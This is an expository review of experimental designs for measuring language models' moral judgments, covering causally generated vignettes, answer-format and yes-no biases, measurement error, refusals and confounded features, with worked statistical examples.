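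GPT-4 then turned the graph into text in two stages. In the first, it filled the basic slots: an agent, an action, a harm, a good outcome, a preventable cause and an unpreventable one. It often confused the means and side-effect stories when it wrote both in a single answer, so the researchers requested them separately. In the second stage, GPT-4 wrote the sentences for evitable and inevitable harm and for commission and omission, and a program joined the pieces into stories. People had to supervise only the first stage.

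One scenario is about Noor, an architect with the opportunity to renovate a city park. As a means to improving its facilities, the renovation requires temporarily depriving residents of a beloved recreational space, which causes inconvenience and disappointment. Three of the eight versions continue like this:

| Version | What would happen otherwise | What Noor does |
|---|---|---|
| Means, evitable, commission | Without the renovation, residents would keep the space | Renovates the park |
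| Means, inevitable, commission | Residents would lose the space anyway, because of a city mandate for construction | Renovates the park |
| Means, evitable, omission | Her colleague is the one renovating, and residents would keep the space if Noor prevented it | Does not prevent the renovation |

The fourth version in which the harm is a means combines the colleague with an unpreventable cause. The other four versions repeat the pattern with the harm as a side effect.

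Every scenario provides four matched pairs for each feature. To estimate the effect of evitability, for example, one can compare Noor's evitable and inevitable stories within each combination of the other two features. People's opinions of architects or parks apply equally to both stories, so they cancel out. Pairs that contrast means with side effects are less closely matched, because GPT-4 wrote those stories in separate answers and may have described a different harm in each.

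### Balancing harms and goods

Fränken and colleagues' first experiment tested how bad the harms and how good the benefits seemed. They had asked GPT-4 for two levels of intensity: a mild harm paired with a mild good, and a severe harm paired with a very good outcome. Eighty people rated sentences from ten scenarios on a seven-point scale from very bad to very good. Each person saw 40 of the 80 sentences, and half the participants used a reversed scale.

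Severe harms scored 1.42 points worse than mild ones (95% credible interval 1.32 to 1.53), and very good outcomes scored 0.69 points better than mildly good ones (0.59 to 0.81). Ratings did not credibly differ between the means and side-effect stories, which is reassuring because GPT-4 wrote them separately.

The intensity levels are less balanced than the researchers intended. Going from mild to severe worsens the harm by about twice as much as it improves the good, so the severe stories have a worse trade-off as well as higher stakes. This doesn't affect the second experiment, which used only the mild stories. The researchers had found in earlier work that a severe harm can overshadow everything else.

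### How people and two models judged the stories

In the second experiment, 100 people rated the mild versions of the same ten scenarios. Each person read 16 stories, two from each of the eight conditions, so every story received 20 ratings. The participants rated how permissible the agent's behaviour was and whether the agent intended the bad outcome. The estimates are differences in these ratings, so they are not comparable with the AMCEs from choices between two options:

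| Comparison | Permissibility (95% interval) | Intention (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Means minus side effect | −0.09 (−0.16 to −0.03) | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.27) |
| Evitable minus inevitable | −0.24 (−0.31 to −0.18) | 0.33 (0.25 to 0.41) |
| Commission minus omission | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.15) | 0.03 (−0.06 to 0.11) |

As the researchers had predicted, people judged a harm less permissible and more intentional when it was a means to an end and when it was avoidable. Avoidability had the larger effect.

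They had also predicted that causing a harm would seem less permissible than letting it happen. The estimate for permissibility is in the opposite direction, and its interval excludes zero. The text of the article reports no credible effect of commission and omission, which is right if it means none in the predicted direction. But by the standard the researchers used for the other two features, people found it slightly more permissible to cause the harm than to allow it, and this unpredicted effect is almost as large as the one for means. I would not base a theory on it, since with only ten scenarios one or two odd stories could produce a difference of this size.

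GPT-4 and Claude 2 rated the same 80 stories, GPT-4 20 times each and Claude 2 five times. Both gave lower permissibility and higher intention ratings when the harm was a means and when it was avoidable. Commission had no clear effect on either model's permissibility ratings. Both models' ratings correlated positively with people's, but less so for intention, where the models often took no position or gave the lowest possible rating.

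GPT-4's sensitivity to means contrasts with its results in MoCa, where it showed no clear preference for side effects. Matched stories may have revealed a preference that the pooled comparison did not show, but the two studies also used different stories and answer formats, which could also explain the difference.

### What else changes between the versions

A causal template guarantees that the experimenter changes the intended arrow in the graph. It doesn't guarantee that nothing else changes in the story.

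Omission is the clearest case. Noor acts alone in the commission version, but the omission version adds a colleague, who renovates the park instead. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of omission and a second person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people find it 0.10 points more permissible to allow the harm than to cause it, but 0.18 points less permissible to stand by when a colleague is responsible. Commission would then be rated 0.08 points more permissible than omission, as it was in the experiment, even though people do draw the distinction the researchers were looking for.

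Fränken and colleagues suggest the second agent as a reason for the weak result. A third version, in which the park closes automatically unless Noor cancels the closure, would involve a failure to act but no colleague. Comparing it with the commission version would give the effect of omission, and comparing it with the colleague version would give the effect of the second agent.

The researchers also point out that readers of the evitable versions may assume someone else will renovate the park if Noor doesn't, so the harm may seem inevitable. In the inevitable version, the city mandate may suggest that the renovation has official approval.

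The park story is also a poor example of harm as a means, because the plan doesn't depend on the harm. The work requires closing the park, but the park would be improved just as much if the closure didn't inconvenience or disappoint any residents. By this test the harm is a side effect, even though the story uses the words "as a means to". If other scenarios have the same fault, that would help explain why means had a so much smaller effect than evitability.

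The mild harms also limit the results. Few people have strong moral views about a temporarily closed park, and the distinction between means and side effects may matter much more when someone dies. The mildness cannot bias the comparison between the eight versions, because all of them are equally mild.

Finally, GPT-4 both wrote and judged the stories. If it wrote a story to be about a means, it will probably classify the story that way, whether or not other readers do. It may also respond differently to text in its own style. Claude 2 did not write the stories and showed a similar pattern, so GPT-4's authorship can't be the whole explanation, but it still makes a direct comparison of the two models uneven.

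### Checking the generated text

A *manipulation check* tests whether readers notice the feature that the experimenter meant to vary. After they read about Noor, the experimenter could ask them whether the improvements depended on residents losing out, whether the residents would have lost out anyway, and whether Noor brought it about. If readers of the means and side-effect versions gave the same answers to the first question, a small difference in their verdicts would not show whether people care about the distinction.

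The intention ratings in OffTheRails can't serve as a check on which feature a reader noticed, because they rose more for evitable harms than for harms used as a means.

Language models need the same check. Nie and colleagues gave models a few annotated examples and asked them to identify the level of each feature in other stories. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was right 85.5% of the time for causal stories but only 70.9% for moral ones, where guessing between two levels would give about 50%. If a feature has no effect on such a model's verdicts, the model may have failed to detect it.

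While manipulation checks cover the features that should change, *independent ratings* cover those that should stay the same, such as how severe and how likely the harm is, whether the act is legal, and how much authority the agent has. The first OffTheRails experiment collected such ratings for severity and benefit, and sensibly showed raters the harm without the good outcome it served. Someone who reads the whole story may rate a harm as worse because it is a means, and an analyst who then adjusted for severity would remove part of the effect under study. It is safer to have the parts rated separately and to rewrite or drop faulty stories before collecting any verdicts.

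Telling the writing model what to avoid is useful, but its dilemmas still need to be checked. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) lists 14 rules for generating dilemmas, including that all options be equally convincing and that the scenario never mention being a moral dilemma. Noor's story would break the latter rule, because it begins by saying that she faces one. Only readers can establish whether two options are equally convincing.

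van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, checked a sample by hand. They took 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write nearly 30,000 altered versions. Some alterations were trivial, such as a change in the weather, and others retold the story from a different point of view. Two reviewers audited 100 of the altered versions. They judged that all of them preserved the core conflict and that 94% passed every check, while the rest had minor faults such as a shift in tone.

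Whether a 6% fault rate is acceptable depends on the size of the effect. The trivial edits changed 7.5% of four language models' verdicts, while the changes in point of view changed 24.3%. If faults were equally common in both groups and every fault changed a verdict, faults could explain most of the changes from trivial edits but only a quarter of those from point of view. The 7.5% is small anyway, since the models gave different verdicts on 4% to 13% of the unaltered dilemmas when asked again.

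van Nuenen and Sachdeva also kept Gemini out of the test, so that no model judged stories it had written. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) took a different route and divided the writing of 600 dilemmas among o4-mini, GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. A mixture alone only dilutes the problem. But if each model judges all the stories, the writer becomes one more feature of the design, and the analyst can test whether a model's effects differ on stories of its own.

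### Adding context to existing dilemmas

To test sensitivity to context, Sauter and Schirmer started from existing dilemmas instead of a causal graph. GPT-4o wrote up to three variants of each dilemma, with instructions to keep the actions, the number of agents and the core outcome fixed. They reviewed the variants by hand and left out those that made no sense, such as a family version of a dilemma with only one person in it. The 22 models they tested included GPT-4o mini but not GPT-4o.

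Some unintended changes remained, even in the published example, the hostage dilemma. The variant meant to spell out the benefits adds a new one, that killing the gang's leader could prevent further crimes by the gang. A model that becomes more likely to favor killing him may therefore be responding to better consequences rather than more explicit ones. The emotional variant adds a recording of the hostages' screams, which also shows that they were alive when it was made.

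The variants also differ in length. The original descriptions average about 36 words, the family ones 38, and the emotional ones 49. A useful control would add a morally irrelevant clause of the same length, but Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they didn't have one. Random instability is unlikely to explain their results, because it would shift verdicts in both directions, and nearly all of their models shifted towards breaking the rule.

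Comparing the three kinds of context is riskier because leaving out unsuitable variants made the sets of dilemmas different. For cheating, there are 27 explicit-benefit variants, one family variant and no emotional ones. Models shifted most when the benefits were explicit, while people shifted most when the victims were family (by 12 percentage points, against 8 for explicit benefits). But the models' averages come from the full dataset, and the human ones come from 20 dilemmas covering four of its ten moral rules, so part of this contrast may come from the choice of dilemmas. It would be fairer to rank the contexts for models using only the 108 dilemmas that have all three variants, and to compare models with people using only the 20 that people judged.

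### Dilemmas with pictures

The closest successor to OffTheRails is the Moral Dilemma Simulation, built for models that accept images as well as text (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*). It has 23 dilemmas, each in eight versions that cross three binary features: whether the harm is a means or a side effect, whether the agent uses personal force, and whether the agent benefits. The program can also vary the characters' species, race, profession and age, and it draws each scene in the style of a video game. The full set has 84,240 samples.

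One part of the set held the characters fixed and varied the ratio of lives saved to lives lost from 1:10 to 10:1. With text alone, Meta's LLaMA-3.2-90B acted about 10% of the time at the worst ratio and 60% at the best. With the picture, it acted 30% to 35% of the time at every ratio. LLaVA-v1.6-34B, an older research model, went from almost never acting to almost always acting. The picture included the written dilemma, and all six models could read it accurately.

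Yang and colleagues tested whether the extra detail in the scene had weakened the effect of numbers. They had each model describe the picture, copy out the text, and then decide from its own description. The answers mostly resembled those for text alone, so the image itself seems to have weakened the effect. An effect measured in written dilemmas may therefore not hold when the same model is shown a scene.

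The eight versions themselves are less certain. After a program filled in the templates, GPT-4.1-mini rewrote them to sound more natural, which added another step where a language model could have changed something by accident. To test the content, the researchers had Gemini describe the pictures and showed that words about authority, purity and so on formed separate groups. This confirms that the dilemmas are about the right subjects, but not that the rewritten means and side-effect versions differ only in the role of the harm.

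### MORPH-1K

Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, added morally irrelevant material and tested whether models' responses stayed stable, whereas the usual approach is to change something morally relevant and look for an effect. Their MORPH-1K set contains 1,000 short stories, and models list the morally relevant features of each instead of giving a verdict. The results therefore measure which features a model identifies, which may differ from those that affect its verdicts.

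The stories come from a grid of topics, not a causal graph. One axis has 50 entries based on Moral Foundations Theory, which groups moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each foundation has a positive and a negative pole, such as care and harm. The entries are the ten single poles and the 40 pairs of poles from different foundations. The other axis has four social settings, from personal relationships to the treatment of outsiders, so the grid has 200 cells.

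Claude Opus 4.6 generated themes from a dictionary that scores words for their moral associations, and GPT-5.4 wrote 4,532 stories around them. An automatic filter used the same dictionary to reject 318 stories that had too few moral words or too weak a link to the intended moral foundation. The researchers then selected about five stories per cell, favoring those with the highest scores.

This selection probably makes the task easier, because it favours stories that state their moral content explicitly. *Discerning What Matters* (2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers that reused OffTheRails stories among others, examined whether explicitly stating the relevant features in a vignette affects how competent models appear. Its conclusions about models were more pessimistic than those of MORPH-1K.

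Kilov and colleagues added three kinds of noise: an unrelated emotional or neutral anecdote, an unrelated chat history, or irrelevant details within the story. GPT-5.4 wrote the details. The filter accepted these details if they lowered the ratio of moral to non-moral words, which almost any neutral addition does. Two experts reviewed 30 of the altered stories and agreed almost completely that the additions were irrelevant.

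The published example makes me doubt that a model is distracted whenever it mentions the added details. Anika wants to replace her family's New Year ritual, in which relatives divide up the care of the elderly, with a paid agency. The noisy version adds ticking clocks and creaking chairs, but also that Anika works as a nurse and that her mother sighs softly. A nurse may know more than her relatives about what the elderly need, and the sigh suggests that the proposal hurts her mother, so a model might mention either detail without being distracted.

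The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which had helped to write the test. The noise significantly changed the number of features listed in 34 of the 40 combinations of model and noise. The researchers compared the content of the answers using *embeddings*, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They matched each feature in one answer to its closest counterpart in the other and averaged the similarities. The models' averages ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, well above the 0.57 to 0.69 for answers to unrelated stories. The researchers concluded that noise changes the format of the feature lists more than their moral content.

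Scoring far above unrelated stories is a weak test. Suppose a model lists ten features, and each has a counterpart with a similarity of 0.88. If noise makes the model drop one feature, and the closest remaining counterpart has a similarity of only 0.60, the average falls to 0.852. The model could have missed the most important consideration and still have one of the best scores in the study.

Kilov and colleagues showed that the measure can detect a collapse, because a tiny model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, scored near or below the level for unrelated stories under several kinds of noise. They also acknowledge that the changes in number might reflect moral changes too fine for the measure. Comparing two sets of answers to the same unaltered story would help by showing how high the similarity can go without noise.

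## Answer order, wording and refusals

GPT-4o mini answered "Case 1" to all of Xu and colleagues' driving dilemmas. Because the answer format was fixed, it is unclear whether the model favored pedestrians or just favored that answer. Researchers can address this by treating the format as a further set of features and crossing those too. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) does this with ten recent models.

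### What a "yes" combines

A model may answer "yes" to "Do you approve of this act?" because it endorses the act, because it favors the word "yes", or because it favors the first option, which is usually "yes". If it also answers "yes" to "Do you oppose this act?", the two answers conflict, but they don't show which bias caused the conflict.

Huang crossed the two questions with the order of the options, so that "yes" came first in half the prompts and second in the other half. This separates the word from its position. But "yes" still always affirms what the question proposes, so a habit of saying the word looks the same as a habit of affirming. To separate those, Huang replaced the words with letters and varied which letter meant yes:

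| Question | "A" means | Listed first | Answer that supports the act | Its position | Its meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve? | yes | A | A | first | yes |
| Approve? | yes | B | A | second | yes |
| Approve? | no | A | B | second | yes |
| Approve? | no | B | B | first | yes |
| Oppose? | yes | A | B | second | no |
| Oppose? | yes | B | B | first | no |
| Oppose? | no | A | A | first | no |
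| Oppose? | no | B | A | second | no |

The answer that supports the act is A in four rows and B in the other four. Within each group of four, it comes first in two rows and means yes in two. Subtracting the average support in the B rows from the average in the A rows therefore gives the pull of the letter A alone. Grouping the rows by position, or by whether the supporting answer means yes, and subtracting in the same way gives the pull of the first position and the pull towards affirming. Averaging support across all eight rows gives the model's stance on the act, because each pull favours the act in four rows and counts against it in four.

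### What Huang found

The study used 20 established dilemmas, on subjects from sacrificing people to assisted dying. In each dilemma, one option causes harm or breaks a moral rule for the greater good, and the other follows the rule. Huang ran models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in 23 configurations, which differed in model and in the amount of reasoning requested. The models answered 1.35 million questions in total, each in a fresh session.

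The pulls run from −1 to 1. As with the Moral Machine's effects, a pull of $d$ means the favoured answer gets a share of $(1+d)/2$. A respondent who treats "approve" and "oppose" as opposites says "yes" to exactly one question in each pair, so the pull towards "yes" is zero.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had the largest pull. With "yes" listed first, it was −0.91, so the model said "yes" to only about 4.5% of the questions, whichever way Huang asked them. A preference for the word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this, and a preference for the last option accounted for −0.21. With "no" listed first, the two preferences opposed each other and the pull weakened to −0.49.

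Sonnet 4.5 had almost no tendency to answer "no" twice once letters replaced the words (0.04), although only 11 dilemmas contributed complete data to that estimate. This is evidence against the charitable explanation that such answers reflect having no view on the act. Someone who neither approves nor opposes an act can honestly say "no" twice, but would also choose the letter meaning no both times.

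Some newer models had the opposite profile. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, had a pull of only −0.08 on the simple yes-or-no comparison when it ran without reasoning, and the interval included zero. When it answered with letters, its pull towards affirming was 0.42, so it picked the letter that meant yes about 71% of the time. Huang calls this *verdict attachment*, a name that can mislead because the pull is towards agreeing with whatever the question proposes, not towards approving of the act. The effect appeared with five pairs of labels and at all three levels of reasoning, with estimates from 0.16 to 0.42.

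Huang concludes that a balanced yes-or-no test can miss a large bias. That may be right, but a pull towards affirming should also appear in ordinary yes-or-no questions, where "yes" is the affirmative answer. Luna's word pull is near zero there, so either a pull away from the word "yes" cancels it, or the pull towards affirming arises only when symbols replace the words. If the second explanation is correct, the plain question did not bias Luna's answers, and the bias came from using letters in place of "yes" and "no".

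The wording of the question matters too. Luna's pull was 0.42 when Huang reversed the question by changing only the verb, from "approve" to "oppose". It fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, with intervals that included zero, when Huang instead wrote two complete questions, each proposing one of the two courses. The 0.42 therefore applies to one way of reversing a question and may not describe Luna in general.

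Extended reasoning reduced the largest biases, but not always every component of them. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly eliminated the position pull but left the word pull in place. Requesting reasoning also doesn't guarantee that a model will do any. Claude Sonnet 5 at low effort produced no reasoning tokens in 99.1% of its answers.

### Asking without a yes or no

Huang also measured each model's stance in two ways without yes-or-no answers. First, the models rated how acceptable each course of action was, under 24 combinations of scale, wording and direction. Second, they stated a decision in their own words, and another model classified it as following the greater good, following the rule or making no clear commitment.

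Two families of classifying models agreed on 99.3% of the statements that both scored, and never assigned opposite decisions. Across dilemmas, the classified decisions correlated with the graded ratings at a median of 0.87 per configuration, and the average over the crossed yes-or-no forms did equally well. This is good evidence that the models rank the dilemmas consistently, but a correlation does not show that two methods put the line between approval and disapproval in the same place.

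For a factorial experiment, free text therefore looks like a practical alternative to letters, though each answer requires a second model call. It does not remove the forced choice. One of Huang's twelve prompts begins "You must decide" and asks for a single course of action, so the 97.5% of answers that both families classified as a clear decision are weak evidence of how often a model would have stayed neutral if allowed.

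### How random errors shrink an effect

Suppose a model would approve of an act with probability $p$, but its recorded answer flips with probability $e$, whatever the scenario. The recorded approval rate is

$$p(1-e) + (1-p)e = e + (1-2e)\,p.$$

When a feature changes $p$ from $p_0$ to $p_1$, the added $e$ cancels and the recorded effect is $(1-2e)(p_1-p_0)$. With $e = 0.15$, a true effect of 0.40 shrinks to 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.28. Interactions shrink by the same factor. At $e = 0.5$ the recorded effect is zero, because the answers are coin flips.

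This matters most when comparing models. If a feature has the same true effect of 0.40 in two models, but one model has a flip rate of 0.05 and the other 0.25, the estimates will be 0.36 and 0.20. The feature will appear to have little more than half as much effect in the second model as in the first. Collecting more answers narrows the intervals around these estimates but doesn't bring the estimates closer to 0.40.

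The same problem arises in political scientists' surveys of people. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) repeated eight prominent conjoint studies and found that much of the variation in answers was effectively random noise. They propose a correction, which requires the survey to ask each respondent one question twice, according to *Correct Measurement-Error Bias*, a guide to the accompanying software. For existing surveys without a repeated question, King (2025), one of the five researchers, suggested in a talk with the same title as the paper that analysts extrapolate how consistently respondents would have answered.

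The constant-flip model shows why one repeated question can be enough. Two answers to the same question agree if neither flips or both do, so if the underlying preference is fixed and the flips are independent, the agreement rate is

$$A = (1-e)^2 + e^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad 1-2e = \sqrt{2A-1}.$$

At $e = 0.15$, the answers agree 74.5% of the time. The square root of 2 × 0.745 − 1 is 0.70, and dividing the recorded 0.28 by 0.70 recovers 0.40.

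Repeating an identical prompt to a language model is easy but reveals only random errors. A model might choose the first option in 30% of scenarios, whatever it contains, and follow a fixed preference in the rest. With balanced order, an effect of 0.40 again shrinks to 0.28. But repeating each prompt gives the same answer every time, so $A = 1$ and the formula leaves 0.28 uncorrected. Swapping the options in the repeated prompt changes 30% of the choices, which reveals the order bias. The effect should then be divided by the agreement rate itself, 0.70, because these errors are not random flips.

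In Huang's graded ratings, chance differences between repeats explained a median of only 9.8% of the variation across equivalent questions. The rest came from the form of the question. Researchers studying language models should therefore repeat each question in a different form as well as in the same form.

### What balancing the order removes

Balancing the answer order removes a position bias that shifts a probability by a fixed amount. Suppose a feature raises approval from 0.40 to 0.60, and approval gains 0.20 when the approving answer comes first and loses 0.20 when it comes second. The feature then raises approval from 0.60 to 0.80 in the first order and from 0.20 to 0.40 in the second. Its effect is 0.20 in both orders, and averaging them cancels the bias.

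Probabilities cannot go above 1 or below 0, however, so a strong bias leaves little room for anything else. A logit shows this. Let a feature raise the log-odds of approval by 1, from −0.5 to 0.5, and let position add or subtract 3:

| Approving answer | Approval without the feature | Approval with it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No position bias | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| Listed first | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
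| Listed second | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

Average approval stays close to 0.5 when answer order is balanced, so the model appears to have no bias towards either answer, but the feature's effect is 0.05 instead of 0.24. A logit that includes position would recover the coefficient of 1 in this example, so it is worth recording the answer order in every prompt as well as randomising it.

A format bias can look small if a model has a firm view on most of the dilemmas tested. Huang found that format biases had the largest effect when a model was close to undecided and no effect when it had a firm view. Google's Gemini 3 Flash showed small effects on average, but it was close to undecided on only three of the 18 dilemmas analysed. A fitted curve suggested that it had two large biases in opposite directions, one towards "no" and one towards the first option. Testing it on more dilemmas where it was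 close to undecided could have revealed them.

### When the labels carry the features

Balance fails if a feature tends to appear under one label. This happened in the Moral Machine scenarios that Takemoto generated for language models. In Oh and Demberg's replication, answering "Case 1" saved the larger group in 6,256 of the 8,342 scenarios about number. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore save the larger group 75% of the time and show an effect of 0.50, not far below the human figure, while one that always chose the second option would show an effect of −0.50. The same imbalance, about three to one, affected species, age, status, fitness and gender.

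This explains why relabelling the cases could reverse almost all of Llama 2's effects. With "(A)" and "(B)", the model almost always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer, so it went from slightly favouring the features common in the first case to strongly favouring those common in the second. With balanced scenarios, many effects for some small models fell close to zero. Larger models kept clear effects, although these differed substantially from the published ones.

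Oh and Demberg then gave four open models each balanced scenario in 16 formats, which differed in labels, order, punctuation and minor wording. The largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, made the same choice in all 16 formats for 12.6% of scenarios, and the other three did so for at most 1.3%. This is a demanding standard. If each of the 15 alternative formats independently changed 10% of the answers, only 21% of scenarios would get the same answer in all 16. On average, a single format change altered 16% of Llama 3.1 70B's answers when the labels were "Case 1" and "Case 2", and 25% when they were "(A)" and "(B)".

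The results for separate features are more informative. In one test, Oh and Demberg compared the original answer with answers to an altered prompt under both sets of labels, and counted a flip unless all three matched. For Llama 3.1 70B, the average flip rate was 16% when the groups differed in species and 70% when they differed in gender. Choosing at random between two answers would give a flip rate of 75%.

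Oh and Demberg infer that such models lack the capacity for moral reasoning in these dilemmas. The gender result does not require that explanation. A model that gives no weight to gender must still choose an option, so its answers are unstable. The model could follow the task, since it chose correctly 99% of the time with the original labels when one option killed people and the other spared them. Its instability is a good reason to distrust any estimate of its gender preference, but its species preference persisted through most changes of format.

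### Changing how people tell and judge a story

The formats above do not change the story, but in some of their altered Reddit conflicts, van Nuenen and Sachdeva varied what the narrator reported about other people's opinions. Adding that most people thought the narrator had overreacted made the models blame the narrator more. The models also often blamed narrators more for protesting their innocence.

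The same study also varied the instructions on 1,200 original and altered stories. The models gave a verdict and then explained it, explained first and then gave a verdict, or received only the story with no list of verdicts. Agreement between the verdict-first and explanation-first versions was only 67.6%. All three versions produced the same verdict in 35.7% of cases.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that these choices mattered more than any change to the stories. The comparison is uneven, because they selected equal numbers of stories from four verdict categories for this test, while the flip rates for altered stories came from the full collection of 2,939 conflicts. Stories in which nobody was at fault produced the least stable verdicts, so including more of them would lower agreement. The unstructured answers added another source of error, since a model had to sort them into five categories,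 on which two human annotators agreed only 66.1% of the time.

Flip rates also do not measure how much a feature's effect has changed. If asking for an explanation first makes a model 10 percentage points more likely to blame every narrator, many verdicts flip, but the differences in blame rate between versions of a story stay the same. The feature's effect changes only if the feature interacts with the format, and researchers must cross the two to estimate that interaction.

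### When a model refuses

Many studies discard answers that do not pick an option. This is harmless if refusals are unrelated to the feature under study, although the estimate then applies only to the scenarios that remain. If the feature causes refusals, discarding them undoes the randomisation.

Suppose half of a set of scenarios describe severe harm and half mild harm, and the victim is a child or an adult with equal probability in each half. A model would approve of 20% of the severe acts and 60% of the mild ones whoever the victim was, so age has no effect. But it refuses to answer 80% of the time when a child suffers severe harm, and never otherwise. For adults, approval averages 0.40. For children, the few remaining severe scenarios count for much less, and approval among the answers is

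$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.20 + 1 \times 0.60}{0.2 + 1} \approx 0.53.$$

The model now appears 13 points more willing to approve of an act when it harms a child. Keeping the refusals as a third outcome avoids the mistake:

| Outcome | Adult victim | Child victim | Effect of a child victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves | 0.40 | 0.32 | −0.08 |
| Disapproves | 0.60 | 0.28 | −0.32 |
| Refuses | 0.00 | 0.40 | +0.40 |

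These three effects correctly describe what the model did, and they always add up to zero. They do not show what it would have said if it had answered instead of refusing. Approval in the child scenarios could have been as low as 0.32, if the model would have disapproved every time it refused, or as high as 0.72, if it would have approved every time. The effect on approval therefore lies between −0.08 and 0.32. This range is wide, but it includes the true value of zero.

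Refusals do cluster by content in practice. In Huang's data they came overwhelmingly from two dilemmas about a vet, so the main analysis used the other 18 dilemmas for every model. Refusals also depended on settings with no moral relevance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused nearly all of the 480 graded questions about the vet in two configurations, but answered all of them when Huang gave it a manual reasoning budget.

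Software can fail to read answers that a model has given. Huang's strict program could not read 2,400 of Sonnet 4.6's 6,912 yes-or-no answers at maximum reasoning, nearly all because the model had put the word in bold with a full stop. The program failed more often on dilemmas where the model's stance was weaker, so discarding these answers would have skewed the sample toward the clearer cases.

Pressing a model to answer is also risky, because it can change the model's choices. Oh and Demberg added the instruction "Never ever start your response with 'I'" to prevent answers such as "I cannot choose". When Llama 2 7B made a choice both with and without this instruction, the choice changed 87% of the time under the original labels. Like Takemoto, they excluded a larger Llama 2 that usually declined to choose, though they considered declining appropriate.

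### Offering a tie

A model can refuse because it has detected a forbidden topic, has no preference, or rejects the comparison. An explicit option to declare a tie helps to distinguish these cases, but the formats tested here offer only partial versions of that option. Huang's classifiers could record "no clear commitment", although the models had been asked for a decision. The models in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study could answer that nobody was at fault, that everybody was, or that more information was needed. However, finding nobody at fault is a substantive judgement, which differs from being unable to choose.

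A direct test would give a model a "no preference" option in a random half of the sessions, as Bigman and Gray did with people when they offered equal treatment. Suppose a model saves the women in 70% of two-option scenarios that set women against men, a difference of 0.40. With "no preference" available, it chooses that option 80% of the time, the women 14% and the men 6%, so the difference falls to 0.08. Discarding the "no preference" answers would bring the difference back to 0.40, because the model still saves the women in 70% of the remaining choices, and would hide that it usually declines to choose by gender. The position and label of the "no preference" option also need to change from prompt to prompt, or a habit of picking the last option will look like impartiality.

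## Features that lead a model to infer other facts

Suppose an experimenter randomly describes the victim of a crash as either young or elderly and keeps every other word the same. Because the description is assigned at random, any systematic difference in verdicts must be an effect of changing that word. But someone who reads "elderly" may also assume that the victim is frail, has no young children and has perhaps ten years left to live. The estimate therefore combines the effect of age itself with the effects of these assumptions.

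These inferences matter when researchers interpret the estimated effect of age as its moral weight. Someone who saves the young only because they have more years ahead would save a healthy 70-year-old before a dying 30-year-old, while someone who cares about youth itself might not. The inferences don't matter if a hospital just wants to know whether a model would move elderly patients down a waiting list. The effect of the word "elderly" is then the right quantity to measure, because a patient who loses a place through an assumption about frailty has still lost it.

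### The condition on background beliefs

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, set out what must hold before an experimenter can attribute the effect of a description to the feature it describes. Let $B_i$ be what reader $i$ believes about the facts that the experimenter wants to hold constant, such as the victim's health. The condition is

$$B_i(\text{elderly}) = B_i(\text{young}) \quad \text{for every reader } i.$$

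If changing the feature also changes these background beliefs, the effect of the wording can differ from the effect of the feature in size or even direction. The research question determines which beliefs belong in $B$. A researcher interested in age alone would include frailty in $B$, while one interested in everything that comes with old age would leave it out.

Randomly assigning a feature does not stop readers from inferring other facts from it. Even if the experimenter picks the victim's age at random, readers interpret the story using what they know about the world, where age and health are correlated. Changing the age would leave their other beliefs about the victim unchanged only if they thought the victim's other traits were unrelated to age in the story.

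Dafoe and colleagues tested this with 3,080 Americans, who read about a country developing nuclear weapons. The researchers randomly varied whether the description said the country was a democracy. They then asked about ten facts that the basic story left out, including the country's region, religion, wealth and alliances. The questions concerned the country ten years earlier, so that respondents wouldn't treat these facts as results of democracy. The two groups answered differently on all ten. People who read about a democracy were more likely to picture a rich, mostly white and Christian ally of the United States, so their reluctance to attack it could have come from any of these beliefs.

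In a version that greatly reduced these differences, democracy still lowered support for an attack, so violating the condition doesn't always overturn the conclusion. The basic experiment alone could not have shown this. Language models learn from text about the same world, so they probably make similar associations.

### Explicit labels and names

*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023), an early study of language models, shows how hard it is to choose a description that conveys only one fact. The researchers tested Claude 2.0, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had a language model propose decisions that people might delegate to one, from approving a mortgage to granting parole, and write a template for each with slots for age, race and gender. They reviewed 96 templates by hand and kept 70. In each, a "yes"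 benefited the person described.

Combining nine ages from 20 to 100, three genders and five racial groups gave 135 versions of each template, for a total of 9,450 prompts. A second set of prompts stated the age but conveyed race and gender only through a name.

The researchers converted the probability of "yes" to log-odds and fitted a *mixed-effects model*, a regression that estimates average effects while letting them vary between decisions. For decision $j$ and a person with features $x_k$, it is

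$$\text{log-odds of yes} = (\beta_0 + u_{0j}) + \sum_k (\beta_k + u_{kj})\,x_k + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\beta_k$ is the average effect of a feature over all 70 decisions, and $u_{kj}$ is how far its effect in decision $j$ differs from that average. The baseline is a 60-year-old white man.

With explicit labels, Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and it disfavoured people over 60. When names indicated race and gender instead, the effects of both were much smaller, and the effect for Black people was no longer statistically significant. A name may convey race less reliably than a label does. An explicit label may also lead the model to infer something further, such as that the prompt is a test for discrimination. The comparison cannot separate these explanations.

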